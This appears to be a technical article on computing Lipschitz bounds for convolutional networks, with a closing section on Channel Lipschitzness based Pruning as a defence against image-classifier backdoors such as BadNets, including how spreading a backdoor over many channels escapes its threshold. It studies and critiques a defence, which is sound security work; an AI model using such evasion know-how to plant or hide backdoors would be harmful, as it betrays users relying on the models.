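Depthwise convolutions are another easy case because they filter each channel separately. The largest absolute value among the filters' frequency responses determines the norm, so Runkel and colleagues compute that value. The Toeplitz bound would instead add the squares of all the channels' peaks. When Runkel and colleagues used their method to limit the norms of MobileNetV2 while training it on ImageNet, each pass through the data took only 2% longer.

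Gouk and colleagues give closed formulas for the Lipschitz constants of any layer in the maximum and sum norms. The square root of the product of these two constants is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm and takes very little compute. For a layer with one input channel and two output channels that both use the kernel (1, 1, 1), the bound is √(3 · 6) ≈ 4.24, which is exact. But it doesn't account for cancellation between positive and negative weights, so for a random 3 by 3 kernel with 64 input and output channels, it is about ten times too high.

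### Accuracy on random kernels

Grishina and colleagues compared the four-reshaping and tensor bounds on kernels with random normal weights. Their reference values come from 100 rounds of power iteration on 32 by 32 images with zero padding, so they may be slightly low. The last two columns show each bound divided by the reference:

| Input and output channels | Window | Reference norm | Four reshapings | Tensor norm |
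|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 by 3 | 49.35 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| 512 | 3 by 3 | 135.62 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 5 by 5 | 81.55 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 512 | 5 by 5 | 227.10 | 2.21 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 7 by 7 | 112.94 | 2.60 | 1.13 |
| 512 | 7 by 7 | 315.25 | 2.65 | 1.03 |

The rule for random matrices explains the four-reshaping column. With c input and output channels and a k by k window, the frequency response at one frequency has a norm of about k · 2√c. The best reshaped matrix has ck rows and ck columns, so its bound is about k · 2√(ck). The ratio of the bound to the norm is √k, or 1.73, 2.24 and 2.65 for the three window sizes.

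The tensor bound avoids this loss. For fixed p and q, the kernel reduces to a random c by c matrix with a norm of about 2√c. Choosing the best p and q increases the norm slightly, because they have only k entries each, and the relative increase shrinks as the number of channels grows.

The tensor bound is less accurate when the window size isn't a multiple of the stride. Regrouping then pads the kernel with zeros, but the factor still counts the padded positions. With a stride of 2, the ratios are between 1.14 and 1.26. With a stride of 4 and a 5 by 5 window, padded to 8 by 8, the ratio is 1.55.

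### Accuracy on ResNet18

The next table covers every convolutional layer of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The norms, and the ratios for the four-reshaping and tensor bounds, are from Grishina and colleagues. The Toeplitz ratios are the bounds published in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* divided by the same norms. Only the tensor bound accounts for stride.

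| Kernel | Stride | Norm | Four reshapings | Tensor norm | Toeplitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 2 | 8.20 | 3.53 | 1.82 | 2.71 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 5.99 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 2.94 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 5.30 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 2.89 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 6.95 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 2.37 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 3.80 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 3.62 |
| 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 2 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 5.84 |
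| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 5.69 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 4.14 |
| 128 × 64 × 1 × 1 | 2 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 4.38 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 5.01 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 4.86 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 4.07 |
| 256 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 2 | 3.95 | 2.14 | 1.09 | 9.08 |
| 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 6.45 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 5.89 |
| 256 × 128 × 1 × 1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.89 |
| 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 6.23 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 4.83 |
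| 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 7.53 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 3.88 |
| 512 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 2 | 5.53 | 1.99 | 1.08 | 8.36 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 8.38 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 5.68 |
| 512 × 256 × 1 × 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.79 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 16.26 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 6.80 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 8.43 |

The four-reshaping bound and the tensor bound are both loosest on the first layer. About half of the four-reshaping bound's error there comes from ignoring the stride, and without that effect the ratio would be 1.81. On the 3 by 3 layers with stride 1, the four-reshaping bound is 12 to 56% too high. The tensor bound is 1 to 43% too high across all the 3 by 3 layers.

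The Toeplitz bound is 2.4 to 9.1 times the norm. Treating every layer as having stride 1 changes the range to 1.4 to 7.7. The Toeplitz bound is lower than the four-reshaping bound only in the first layer, which has just three input channels and a large window. A bound on the whole network multiplies these errors across layers.

In the last layers, much of the remaining error arises because zero padding lowers the norm on small images, and a bound that holds for every image size can't account for this reduction. For the final layer, the tensor bound of 7.52 is close to the circular norm of 7.48.

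### Cost, and when to use these bounds

The kernel-only bounds are most useful during training, when the program has to recompute them at every step. Grishina and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, took 141.0 seconds per pass through the data without a penalty on layer norms. The four-reshaping and tensor penalties each raised this to about 144 seconds, and the Toeplitz penalty raised it to 242.5 seconds. Gram iteration on the frequency responses ran out of memory.

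*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* reports the opposite speed ranking on CIFAR-10, where the four-reshaping penalty took 38.4 seconds per pass, longer than Gram iteration. The number of iterations probably explains part of the difference, since that comparison used ten rounds of power iteration for the reshaped matrices, while Grishina and colleagues ran one round per step and reused the previous vectors.

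A tighter bound doesn't necessarily make a better penalty. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose from 73.84% to 74.99% with the tensor penalty and to 74.91% with the four-reshaping penalty. But a very loose bound can reduce accuracy, as the Toeplitz penalty did in the CIFAR-10 comparison, from 93.3% to 90.7%. Because the bound overestimated the norms, training pushed the norms of some layers well below the target of 1.

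The frequency response on a 32 by 32 grid, multiplied by the cosine correction factor, is usually the better choice for a one-time check of a finished network with 3 by 3 kernels. For a layer with 512 input and output channels, the responses on that grid take up about 2 gigabytes in single precision, but a program can process them one frequency at a time.

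## From layer bounds to a bound on the whole network

A bound on the whole network combines the Lipschitz bounds of its parts. These bounds multiply for layers in sequence and add for parallel branches whose outputs the network sums. Every part needs a valid bound, including pooling and normalization, and errors in the layer bounds multiply too.

### The product bound

Suppose a network applies g and then f, and let L_g and L_f be upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. For any two inputs:

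‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L_f · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L_f · L_g · ‖x − x′‖

The first step applies the definition of L_f to g(x) and g(x′), and the second applies the definition of L_g to x and x′. We can repeat this argument for each additional layer, so the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants.

In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) trace this product bound to early work on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. They call it the "worst bound" of those they compare, because even with exact layer norms it is loose unless each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

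The following factors apply to Euclidean distances:

| Part of the network | Factor |
|---|---|
| Convolution or dense layer | spectral norm of its matrix |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Average pooling over s pixels, no overlap | 1/√s |
| Max pooling, no overlap | 1 |
| Max pooling, 3 by 3 windows, stride 2 | 2 |
| Batch normalization at inference | largest \|γ\| / √(σ² + ε) |
| Sum of two branches | L₁ + L₂ |
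| Two branches side by side as separate channels | √(L₁² + L₂²) |

An activation function acts on each number separately, so if its output never changes by more than ρ times the change in its input, summing the squares gives the same factor ρ for the whole layer. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* uses 1 for the sigmoid. This is valid, but the smallest valid factor is 1/4, so each sigmoid layer makes the network's bound another four times larger than necessary.

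### The last dense layer

For a certificate of robustness, Tsuzuku and colleagues use the individual rows of the last dense layer's weight matrix W instead of its norm. Let L_sub be a bound on the network before that layer, and let w_i be the row of W that computes the score of class i. A perturbation of norm r can change the gap between the scores of classes i and j by at most

L_sub · ‖w_i − w_j‖ · r

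The general certificate replaces L_sub · ‖w_i − w_j‖ with √2 · L_sub · ‖W‖, which is always at least as large. For example, if W has the rows (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), then ‖W‖ = 10 and √2 · ‖W‖ ≈ 14.1. The last two rows differ by a vector of length only 2, so swapping those two classes takes a perturbation at least seven times as large as the general certificate implies.

### Pooling

Average pooling replaces each window of s pixels with its mean. If z lists the changes in the window, the mean changes by at most ‖z‖ / √s, with equality when all the pixels change by the same amount. The factor 1/√s is 1/2 for 2 by 2 windows and 1/7 for averaging a whole 7 by 7 image. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that summing the pixels instead gives a factor of √s, which is 7 for that image.

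For average pooling with overlapping windows of width k and stride s, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives the bound ⌈k/s⌉ / k, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 2/3 for 3 by 3 windows with stride 2. Because average pooling is linear, the method for strided convolutions also applies, and it gives a tighter bound of 5/9. The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has norm √5 at stride 2, so averaging three pixels in one direction has norm √5 / 3. The norm for averaging in both directions is the product of two such norms, which is 5/9.

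Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. That value can't change by more than the largest change among the window's pixels, which is at most the Euclidean norm of all the changes in the window. If the windows don't overlap, each pixel's change is counted only once, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1. According to *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, the stride is commonly equal to the window size, which rules out overlap.

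In max pooling with 3 by 3 windows and a stride of 2, neighbouring windows share a row or column. A pixel can belong to as many as four windows, so the squared norm can grow at most fourfold and the norm at most twofold. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove that the bound obtained this way is exact. If one pixel is the maximum of all four windows, raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1, so the output moves by √4 = 2. For a window of width k and stride s, the factor is ⌈k/s⌉.

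*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) shows that if each pixel belongs to at most m windows, the factor is m^(1/p) in the p-norm. When m = 4, the factor is 4 in the sum norm, 2 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm.

Avant and Morgansen note that published bounds sometimes don't account for the overlap between pooling windows. Both Gouk and colleagues and *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* give max pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1 without requiring that the windows don't overlap. AlexNet has three overlapping max-pooling layers, so using 1 for each would make the bound too low by a factor of 8. The written rule in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* uses the number of overlapping windows, 4, instead of its square root, so the resulting bound is valid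 but twice as high as necessary.

### Residual blocks and other branches

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers F, so it computes x + F(x). The triangle inequality gives the rule for any sum of two functions:

‖(f + g)(x) − (f + g)(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g) · ‖x − x′‖

A residual block outputs x + F(x). The identity map has Lipschitz constant 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 + L_F, where L_F is the product of the bounds for the layers in F. If the block changes the image size or the number of channels, the shortcut usually contains a 1 by 1 convolution, and the norm of that convolution replaces the 1. The bounds for successive blocks then multiply.

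Keeping every layer's norm at 1 therefore doesn't keep a residual network's constant at 1. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* explains that if each block computes x + F(x) and F has constant c, the bound grows as (1 + c) to the power of the number of blocks. With c = 0.1 and 50 blocks, the bound is about 117. Dividing each sum by 2 keeps the constant from exceeding 1 if both branches have constants of at most 1. The sum rule can also give a bound that is far too high, because it ignores cancellation. If F(x) = −x, the block always outputs zero, but the bound is 2.

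The appendix of *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* incorrectly handles successive residual blocks by adding each block's L_F to the bound on the network so far. Two blocks x + F(x) with F(x) = 2x together multiply their input by 9, but this rule gives a bound of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The code used for the paper's results probably multiplied the blocks' bounds correctly, because the resulting network bounds differ by factors far too large for a sum.

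Some networks place the outputs of two branches side by side as separate channels. The squared change in the combined output is the sum of the squared changes in the branches, so branches with constants 3 and 4 give a combined constant of at most 5. For networks with many branches, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace the layer product with a linear program. Their bounds for AlexNet and GoogleNet were still about a thousand times their numerical estimates.

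### Batch normalization at inference

At inference, batch normalization multiplies each channel by γ / √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the stored variance, and adds a constant that doesn't affect the bound. The multiplication is by a diagonal matrix, so its norm is the largest absolute value of these factors.

Multiplying this norm by the norm of the preceding convolution gives a valid bound, but often a poor one. Take a 1 by 1 convolution that scales two channels by 10 and 1, followed by batch normalization with factors 0.1 and 1:

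separately: ‖diag(10, 1)‖ · ‖diag(0.1, 1)‖ = 10 · 1 = 10

folded: ‖diag(0.1 · 10, 1 · 1)‖ = ‖diag(1, 1)‖ = 1

The separate calculation combines the largest convolution weight with the largest normalization factor, although they belong to different channels. This also tends to happen in real networks, because a channel with large weights usually has a large variance and therefore a small batch normalization factor.

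Folding means multiplying all the weights of each output channel by that channel's factor before computing the norm:

```
factor = gamma / np.sqrt(var + eps)
folded = kernel * factor[:, None, None, None]
```

Any of the single-layer methods then works on the folded kernel. The exact norm of the folded layer never exceeds the product of the two separate norms, and it can be far smaller when a channel's weights are all zero. That channel's stored variance is close to zero, so with the common setting of γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵ its factor is about 316. Bounding the two layers separately would multiply the network's bound by at least 316, whereas folding multiplies the factor by the zero weights, which cancels it.

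Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the norm of each convolution and its batch normalization jointly. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) also rescales the kernels before bounding the network. It then bounds a residual block by adding the norm of the shortcut to the product of the layer norms in the main branch.

Gouk and colleagues describe residual blocks in which batch normalization and a ReLU come before each convolution. The first normalization in such a block has no convolution directly before it. Its factors can instead go into the convolution after the ReLU, because multiplying by a positive number before or after a ReLU gives the same result if the bias is adjusted. Each factor's absolute value then multiplies the weights of one input channel.

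### What happens if batch normalization is left out

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* notes that papers rarely include batch normalization in a network's Lipschitz constant. But a bound without it doesn't apply to the network in use. For example, halving a kernel halves the norm of the convolution, but it also halves the standard deviation of the output. Once the stored statistics adjust, the normalization factor doubles and the network computes almost the same function.

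A training method that limits only the kernels therefore has little control over the network's constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues cited this as one reason their method, which includes batch normalization, produced better certificates. On a 16-layer residual network for recognizing house numbers, it certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. The methods they compared it with could not match this. Accuracy on unmodified images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training.

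They then replaced the 1 by 1 convolutions of stride 2 with 2 by 2 average pooling followed by a 1 by 1 convolution, and trained for a larger radius. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. The pooling contributes a factor of 1/2 to the bound, while skipping pixels does not reduce it.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that forcing the normalization layers to have norm 1 is too restrictive, because such models tended to diverge or fail to train. It caps the norm at a learned value instead. Gouk and colleagues limited the norms of the normalization layers as well as the convolutions, and this improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer network reached 93.25% accuracy with batch normalization and a limit on the spectral norms, compared with 90.45% with batch normalization alone.

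### Why training mode has no fixed factor

During training, batch normalization subtracts the current batch's mean and uses the batch's variance in the scaling factor. Changing an image changes both statistics, so the layer no longer multiplies its input by a fixed number. The output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch.

Consider a channel with one value per image and a batch of two images. If the values are m + d and m − d, their mean is m and their variance is d². With γ = 1 and no added constant, the outputs are

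d / √(d² + ε) and −d / √(d² + ε)

For large d, the outputs are close to 1 and −1 and barely change with d. Near d = 0, they change 1/√ε times as fast as d, or about 316 times as fast for ε = 10⁻⁵. A factor that holds for every possible batch must therefore be at least this large, whatever the network has learned.

To limit the constant during training, Gouk and colleagues use the moving average of the variance because single-batch values are noisy. Tsuzuku and colleagues also use the inference formula during training and found it works well in practice. The certificate applies to the finished network, whose statistics are fixed.

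### A residual block worked through

The following block processes two channels on a row of pixels whose ends are joined. All biases and stored means are zero, γ is 1 and ε is small enough to ignore.

1. The first convolution filters channel 1 with (1, 2, 1) and channel 2 with (0, 1, 0), without mixing them.
2. Batch normalization has stored variances of 4 and 0.25, so its factors are 0.5 and 2. A ReLU follows.
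3. The second convolution applies (1, 1, 1) within each channel and (−1, 1, −1) between channels. Its norm is 4, as calculated earlier.
4. Batch normalization has a stored variance of 16 for both channels, so both factors are 0.25.
5. The block adds its original input and applies a final ReLU.

Folding turns the first two kernels into (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0). Both have a peak response of 2, so:

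first convolution, folded: 2

second convolution, folded: 4 · 0.25 = 1

main branch: 2 · 1 = 2

whole block: 1 + 2 = 3

Without folding, the first convolution has norm 4 and its normalization has norm 2, which gives a bound of 8 for the main branch and 9 for the block.

The folded bound is exact in this example. If every pixel in both channels is 10, every output is 20. Raising the first channel to 11 and lowering the second to 9 gives outputs of 23 and 17, so the output moves three times as far as the input.

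### Putting ResNet18 together

The same rules apply to ResNet18, which has a first convolution, a max-pooling layer, eight residual blocks and a final average over 7 by 7 pixels before the dense layer. The table uses the norms that Grishina and colleagues report for the convolutions alone:

| Part | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | | 8.20 |
| Max pooling | | 2 |
| Block 1 | 1 + 5.99 × 5.30 | 32.7 |
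| Block 2 | 1 + 6.95 × 3.80 | 27.4 |
| Block 3 | 1.91 + 2.80 × 5.69 | 17.8 |
| Block 4 | 1 + 4.38 × 4.86 | 22.3 |
| Block 5 | 1.22 + 3.95 × 6.45 | 26.7 |
| Block 6 | 1 + 6.23 × 7.53 | 47.9 |
| Block 7 | 2.05 + 5.53 × 8.38 | 48.4 |
| Block 8 | 1 + 16.26 × 6.80 | 111.6 |
| Average pooling | | 1/7 |

The product is about 5.8 × 10¹². It leaves out batch normalization and the dense layer, so it isn't a bound on the actual network. A proper calculation would use upper bounds on the norms of the folded kernels.

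### How layer errors compound

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* compared network bounds for two VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers, and five ResNets, all image classifiers trained on ImageNet. It divides each bound by a reference product obtained from 100 rounds of power iteration on each convolution with zero padding. A ratio of 1 means that a method's bound matches the reference, which may itself be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant.

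| Network | Gram iteration | Four reshapings | Toeplitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| VGG19 | 1.16 | 30.6 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet34 | 1.82 | 4,982 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| ResNet50 | 1.68 | 3,338 | 6.7 × 10³¹ |
| ResNet101 | 1.74 | 4,026 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ |

For the deeper ResNets, the four-reshaping ratios indicate only the order of magnitude, because their standard deviations over 100 runs are about as large as the averages or larger. The paper attributes this variation to power iteration.

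An average overestimate of about 25% per layer is enough to produce the ratio of 88 for ResNet18, because the network has 20 convolutions and 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87. This figure is approximate because three of the convolutions are on shortcuts. Spreading the error over the other 17 gives about 30% per layer.

The sum in each residual block also reduces the error slightly. In the first block, the four-reshaping bounds are 9.32 and 6.28, while the norms with circular padding are 6.00 and 5.34. The ratios of bound to norm for the two layers multiply to 1.83. The corresponding bounds for the whole block are 1 + 9.32 × 6.28 = 59.5 and 1 + 6.00 × 5.34 = 33.0, a ratio of 1.80.

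The ratio of 1.47 for Gram iteration comes almost entirely from padding. The exact decomposition for circular padding gives the same ratio. Across the thirteen 3 by 3 layers with stride 1, the ratios of the circular norms to the zero-padded norms from Grishina and colleagues multiply to 1.42. The last three of these layers, which process 7 by 7 images, account for a factor of 1.29.

These errors reduce the certified radius, since a bound 88 times higher gives a radius 88 times smaller. To keep the total error below 10%, the average error per layer has to stay below about 0.5% for 20 layers in sequence and below about 0.06% for 150.

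## Bounding single channels, and using the bound to find backdoors

The methods for bounding a whole layer also give a bound for each of its output channels. Channels in the same layer share every factor from the earlier layers, so comparing their bounds requires only each channel's own weights. Zheng and colleagues use this comparison to find channels that an attacker may have used to plant a backdoor. The number they compute is not an upper bound, and the method often failed in later tests.

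### The channel Lipschitz constant

The channel Lipschitz constant is the Lipschitz constant of the map from the network's input to one output channel of one layer. Let W_k be the part of the layer matrix that computes channel k, and let L_before be a bound on everything before the layer. Then

channel Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W_k‖ · L_before

In a plain chain of layers, L_before is the product bound of the earlier layers. In a residual network, it also includes the sums for the shortcuts. With the ResNet18 norms from the previous section, which leave out batch normalization, L_before is about 3.6 × 10¹¹ for the first convolution of the last block. Every channel in that convolution has the same L_before, so dropping it doesn't change which channel has the highest bound.

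The channel with the highest bound may not be the most sensitive. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and leaves a second input unchanged, and a ReLU follows. In the next layer, channel A copies the first value and channel B multiplies the second by 5. Channel B has the larger norm (5 against 1) and the larger bound (50 against 10), but its true Lipschitz constant is 5, while channel A's is 10. The bound is calculated as if each channel's weights were aligned with the direction that the earlier layers amplify most, which is true of channel A but not of channel B.

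### The exact norm of one channel

The exact norm of a channel is easier to compute than that of a layer. At each frequency t, the frequency response of a single output channel is a matrix with only one row, whose entries R_ki(t) correspond to the input channels i. Such a matrix has one singular value, the length of the row. For circular padding and stride 1, this gives

‖W_k‖ = largest value over t of √( sum over i of |R_ki(t)|² )

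A wave attains this value if its amplitudes in the input channels are proportional to the complex conjugates of the row's entries. The calculation needs a Fourier transform but no singular value decomposition:

```
R = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(2, 3))
channel_norms = np.sqrt((abs(R)**2).sum(axis=1)).max(axis=(1, 2))
```

A program can process one output channel at a time to save memory. With 512 input channels and a 32 by 32 grid, each output channel requires about half a million complex numbers, or 4 megabytes in single precision.

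The channel norms also limit the norm of the whole layer:

largest ‖W_k‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ≤ √( sum over k of ‖W_k‖² )

The lower limit holds because W_k is a part of W, and the upper limit follows from the same argument as the Toeplitz bound.

The earlier layer has two input and two output channels and the kernels (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). Each output channel has the responses 1 + 2 cos(t) and 1 − 2 cos(t), in one order or the other. Their squares add up to 2 + 8 cos²(t), which peaks at 10, so both channels have norm √10 ≈ 3.16. The layer's norm of 4 lies between this value and the Toeplitz bound of 4.47.

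The lower limit is exact for a layer that copies its channels unchanged. The upper limit is exact if 64 output channels all compute the same thing from one input channel, which makes the layer's norm eight times the norm of each channel. So a layer can have a large norm even if none of its channels has a much larger norm than the others.

### Backdoors and trigger-activated change

In an image classifier, a backdoor usually makes the network assign images containing a trigger to a target class the attacker chooses. In BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, the attacker adds a small pattern as the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. The network learns to associate the pattern with that class. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network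 assigns to the target class, excluding images that truly belong to that class.

Because a small trigger has to change the final classification, Zheng and colleagues reasoned that some channels must be unusually sensitive to it. To measure this sensitivity, they defined trigger-activated change. For each test image x, they ran the network with and without the trigger and calculated how far the output of channel k moved. They then averaged over the images:

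trigger-activated change of channel k = average of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with trigger)‖

Here F_k is the map from the network's input to channel k. The definition of a Lipschitz constant gives an upper limit:

trigger-activated change ≤ channel Lipschitz constant · average of ‖x − (x with trigger)‖

A 3 by 3 trigger on a colour image changes at most 27 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the trigger changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most √27 ≈ 5.2. A channel that reacts strongly to the trigger must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant. But a channel with a large constant may react to edges or textures and ignore the trigger.

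A defender usually doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure trigger-activated change. Zheng and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs only the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and plotted trigger-activated change against a score computed from each channel's weights, separately for each of the 20 convolutional layers. They describe the correlation as strong. Some layers had a few channels with extremely high trigger-activated change, and most of these also had abnormally high scores.

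### How the pruning method works

The resulting method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), removes the channels with the highest scores. The published algorithm processes each convolutional layer as follows:

1. Fold batch normalization into the convolution.
2. Reshape each output channel's weights into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per window position.
3. Take the spectral norm of this matrix as the channel's score, leaving out the factor L_before.
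4. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in the layer.
5. Set a channel's weights to zero if its score exceeds the mean by more than u standard deviations.

Starting from the folded kernel, the NumPy code for steps 2 to 5 is:

```
S = folded.reshape(c_out, c_in, h * w)
scores = np.linalg.norm(S, 2, axis=(1, 2))
remove = scores > scores.mean() + u * scores.std()
folded[remove] = 0
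```

CLP's only setting is the number u, and it doesn't run the network or retrain it afterwards. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU for a ResNet-18, while the fastest of the four methods that Zheng and colleagues compared it with took 12.35 seconds on a GPU.

### Why the score isn't an upper bound

The score uses the reshaped kernel instead of the layer matrix, but Zheng and colleagues still call it an upper bound. As with any reshaped kernel, the score would have to be multiplied by √(hw) to be a valid bound.

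Without that factor, the score is a lower bound on the channel's norm. If at least one window lies entirely inside the image, some row of W_k contains all the channel's weights, so ‖W_k‖ is at least the length of that row. This length is the Frobenius norm of the reshaped kernel S_k, which is never smaller than its spectral norm. For a layer with stride 1:

‖S_k‖ ≤ ‖S_k‖_F ≤ ‖W_k‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖S_k‖

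For either channel of the two-channel layer above, these four numbers are 2, 2.45, 3.16 and 3.46.

Multiplying every score by √(hw) would make them valid bounds without changing which channels CLP removes. But channels differ in how much of this factor they use. Consider two kernels with one input channel:

- **Nine equal weights:** a 3 by 3 kernel with every entry 1/3 has a score of √(9 · 1/9) = 1. On a constant image, each output pixel is 9 · 1/3 = 3 times the input pixel, so the true norm is 3.
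- **One weight:** a 3 by 3 kernel with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere also has a score of 1. It only copies or shifts the image, so its true norm is 1.

CLP gives these channels the same score. If the second kernel had a weight of 2, it would score higher than the first even though its norm is lower.

The difference also matters for small triggers. For a uniformly bright 3 by 3 patch away from the image border, the kernel with nine equal weights produces an output with 2.11 times the patch's norm, while the kernel with a single weight of 1 leaves the norm unchanged.

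In a layer with 63 single-weight channels and one channel with nine equal weights, all 64 scores are 1, so CLP removes nothing. The exact norms are 1 for the first 63 channels and 3 for the last. Their mean is 1.03 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the last channel is almost eight standard deviations above the mean. CLP would remove it at u = 3 if it used exact norms.

The score equals the exact norm for 1 by 1 kernels. For larger kernels, the Fourier calculation would correct the score with little extra computation, although a more accurate norm doesn't necessarily identify backdoors better.

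### What the threshold can remove

The threshold is relative to the other channels in the layer, so it doesn't determine whether a network has a backdoor. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and CLP would remove about six of a ResNet18's 4,800 convolutional output channels even if the network were clean.

The threshold also limits how many channels CLP can remove. Suppose that a fraction q of the channels have a high score a, and the rest have a lower score b. Then

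mean = b + q(a − b)

standard deviation = √(q(1 − q)) · (a − b)

distance of a from the mean, in standard deviations = √((1 − q) / q)

This distance exceeds u only if q is below 1 / (1 + u²), however large a is. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality extends this limit to all sets of scores. CLP can therefore remove at most 10% of a layer's channels at u = 3 and 3.8% at u = 5.

In a layer with 64 channels, at most six can exceed the threshold at u = 3. If seven channels have a score of 100 and the other 57 have a score of 1, the seven raise the standard deviation so much that none of them exceeds the threshold. An attack that uses many channels of a layer can therefore escape removal even if they all have very high norms.

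### The original experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows the percentages before and after pruning:

| Attack and trigger | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch, one target class | 93.86 → 93.46 | 100.00 → 1.38 | 62.99 → 62.94 | 99.89 → 0.61 |
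| BadNets: small patch, each class changed to the next | 94.60 → 93.69 | 93.89 → 1.06 | not tested | not tested |
| Trojan: pattern optimized to activate chosen neurons | 94.06 → 93.54 | 100.00 → 2.06 | 64.09 → 63.86 | 99.99 → 0.77 |
| Clean-label: poisoned images keep their correct labels | 93.14 → 91.89 | 100.00 → 2.84 | 64.94 → 64.71 | 84.74 → 0.41 |
| Blended: faint picture over the whole image | 94.17 → 94.07 | 99.62 → 1.90 | 63.30 → 63.12 | 99.70 → 0.74 |
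| IAB: a different pattern for each image | 93.87 → 92.78 | 97.91 → 9.88 | 61.40 → 59.09 | 98.28 → 8.70 |
| WaNet: slight warping of the image | 94.50 → 94.06 | 99.67 → 0.56 | 60.76 → 59.52 | 99.92 → 1.57 |
| SSBA: a different hidden pattern for each image | not tested | not tested | 66.51 → 63.49 | 99.78 → 0.42 |
| Average | 94.03 → 93.36 | 98.72 → 2.81 | 63.43 → 62.39 | 97.47 → 1.89 |

On these networks, CLP almost eliminated the backdoors and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less on average. The paper also reports that CLP beat four defences that had access to 1% of the clean training data. One of these, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), removes neurons that strongly affect the output when disturbed, and it left an average attack success rate of 18.23% on CIFAR-10. But for three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, ANP's results match those of another method, NAD, to two decimal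 places. This is probably a copying mistake, so the comparison is less reliable than the results for CLP itself.

The best value of u depended on the attack and the architecture. As u decreased, attack success usually fell close to zero well before accuracy dropped. Any value from 3 to 5 worked against the Blended attack. The range of values that worked was narrowest for the clean-label attack, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its channels having less unusual scores. They recommend values between 3 and 4 for most architectures. For VGG-16 the best value was about 9, which is too high to remove any channel from a layer with 64 channels. A defender without images can't measure accuracy or attack success, and so has no direct way to adjust u for a particular network.

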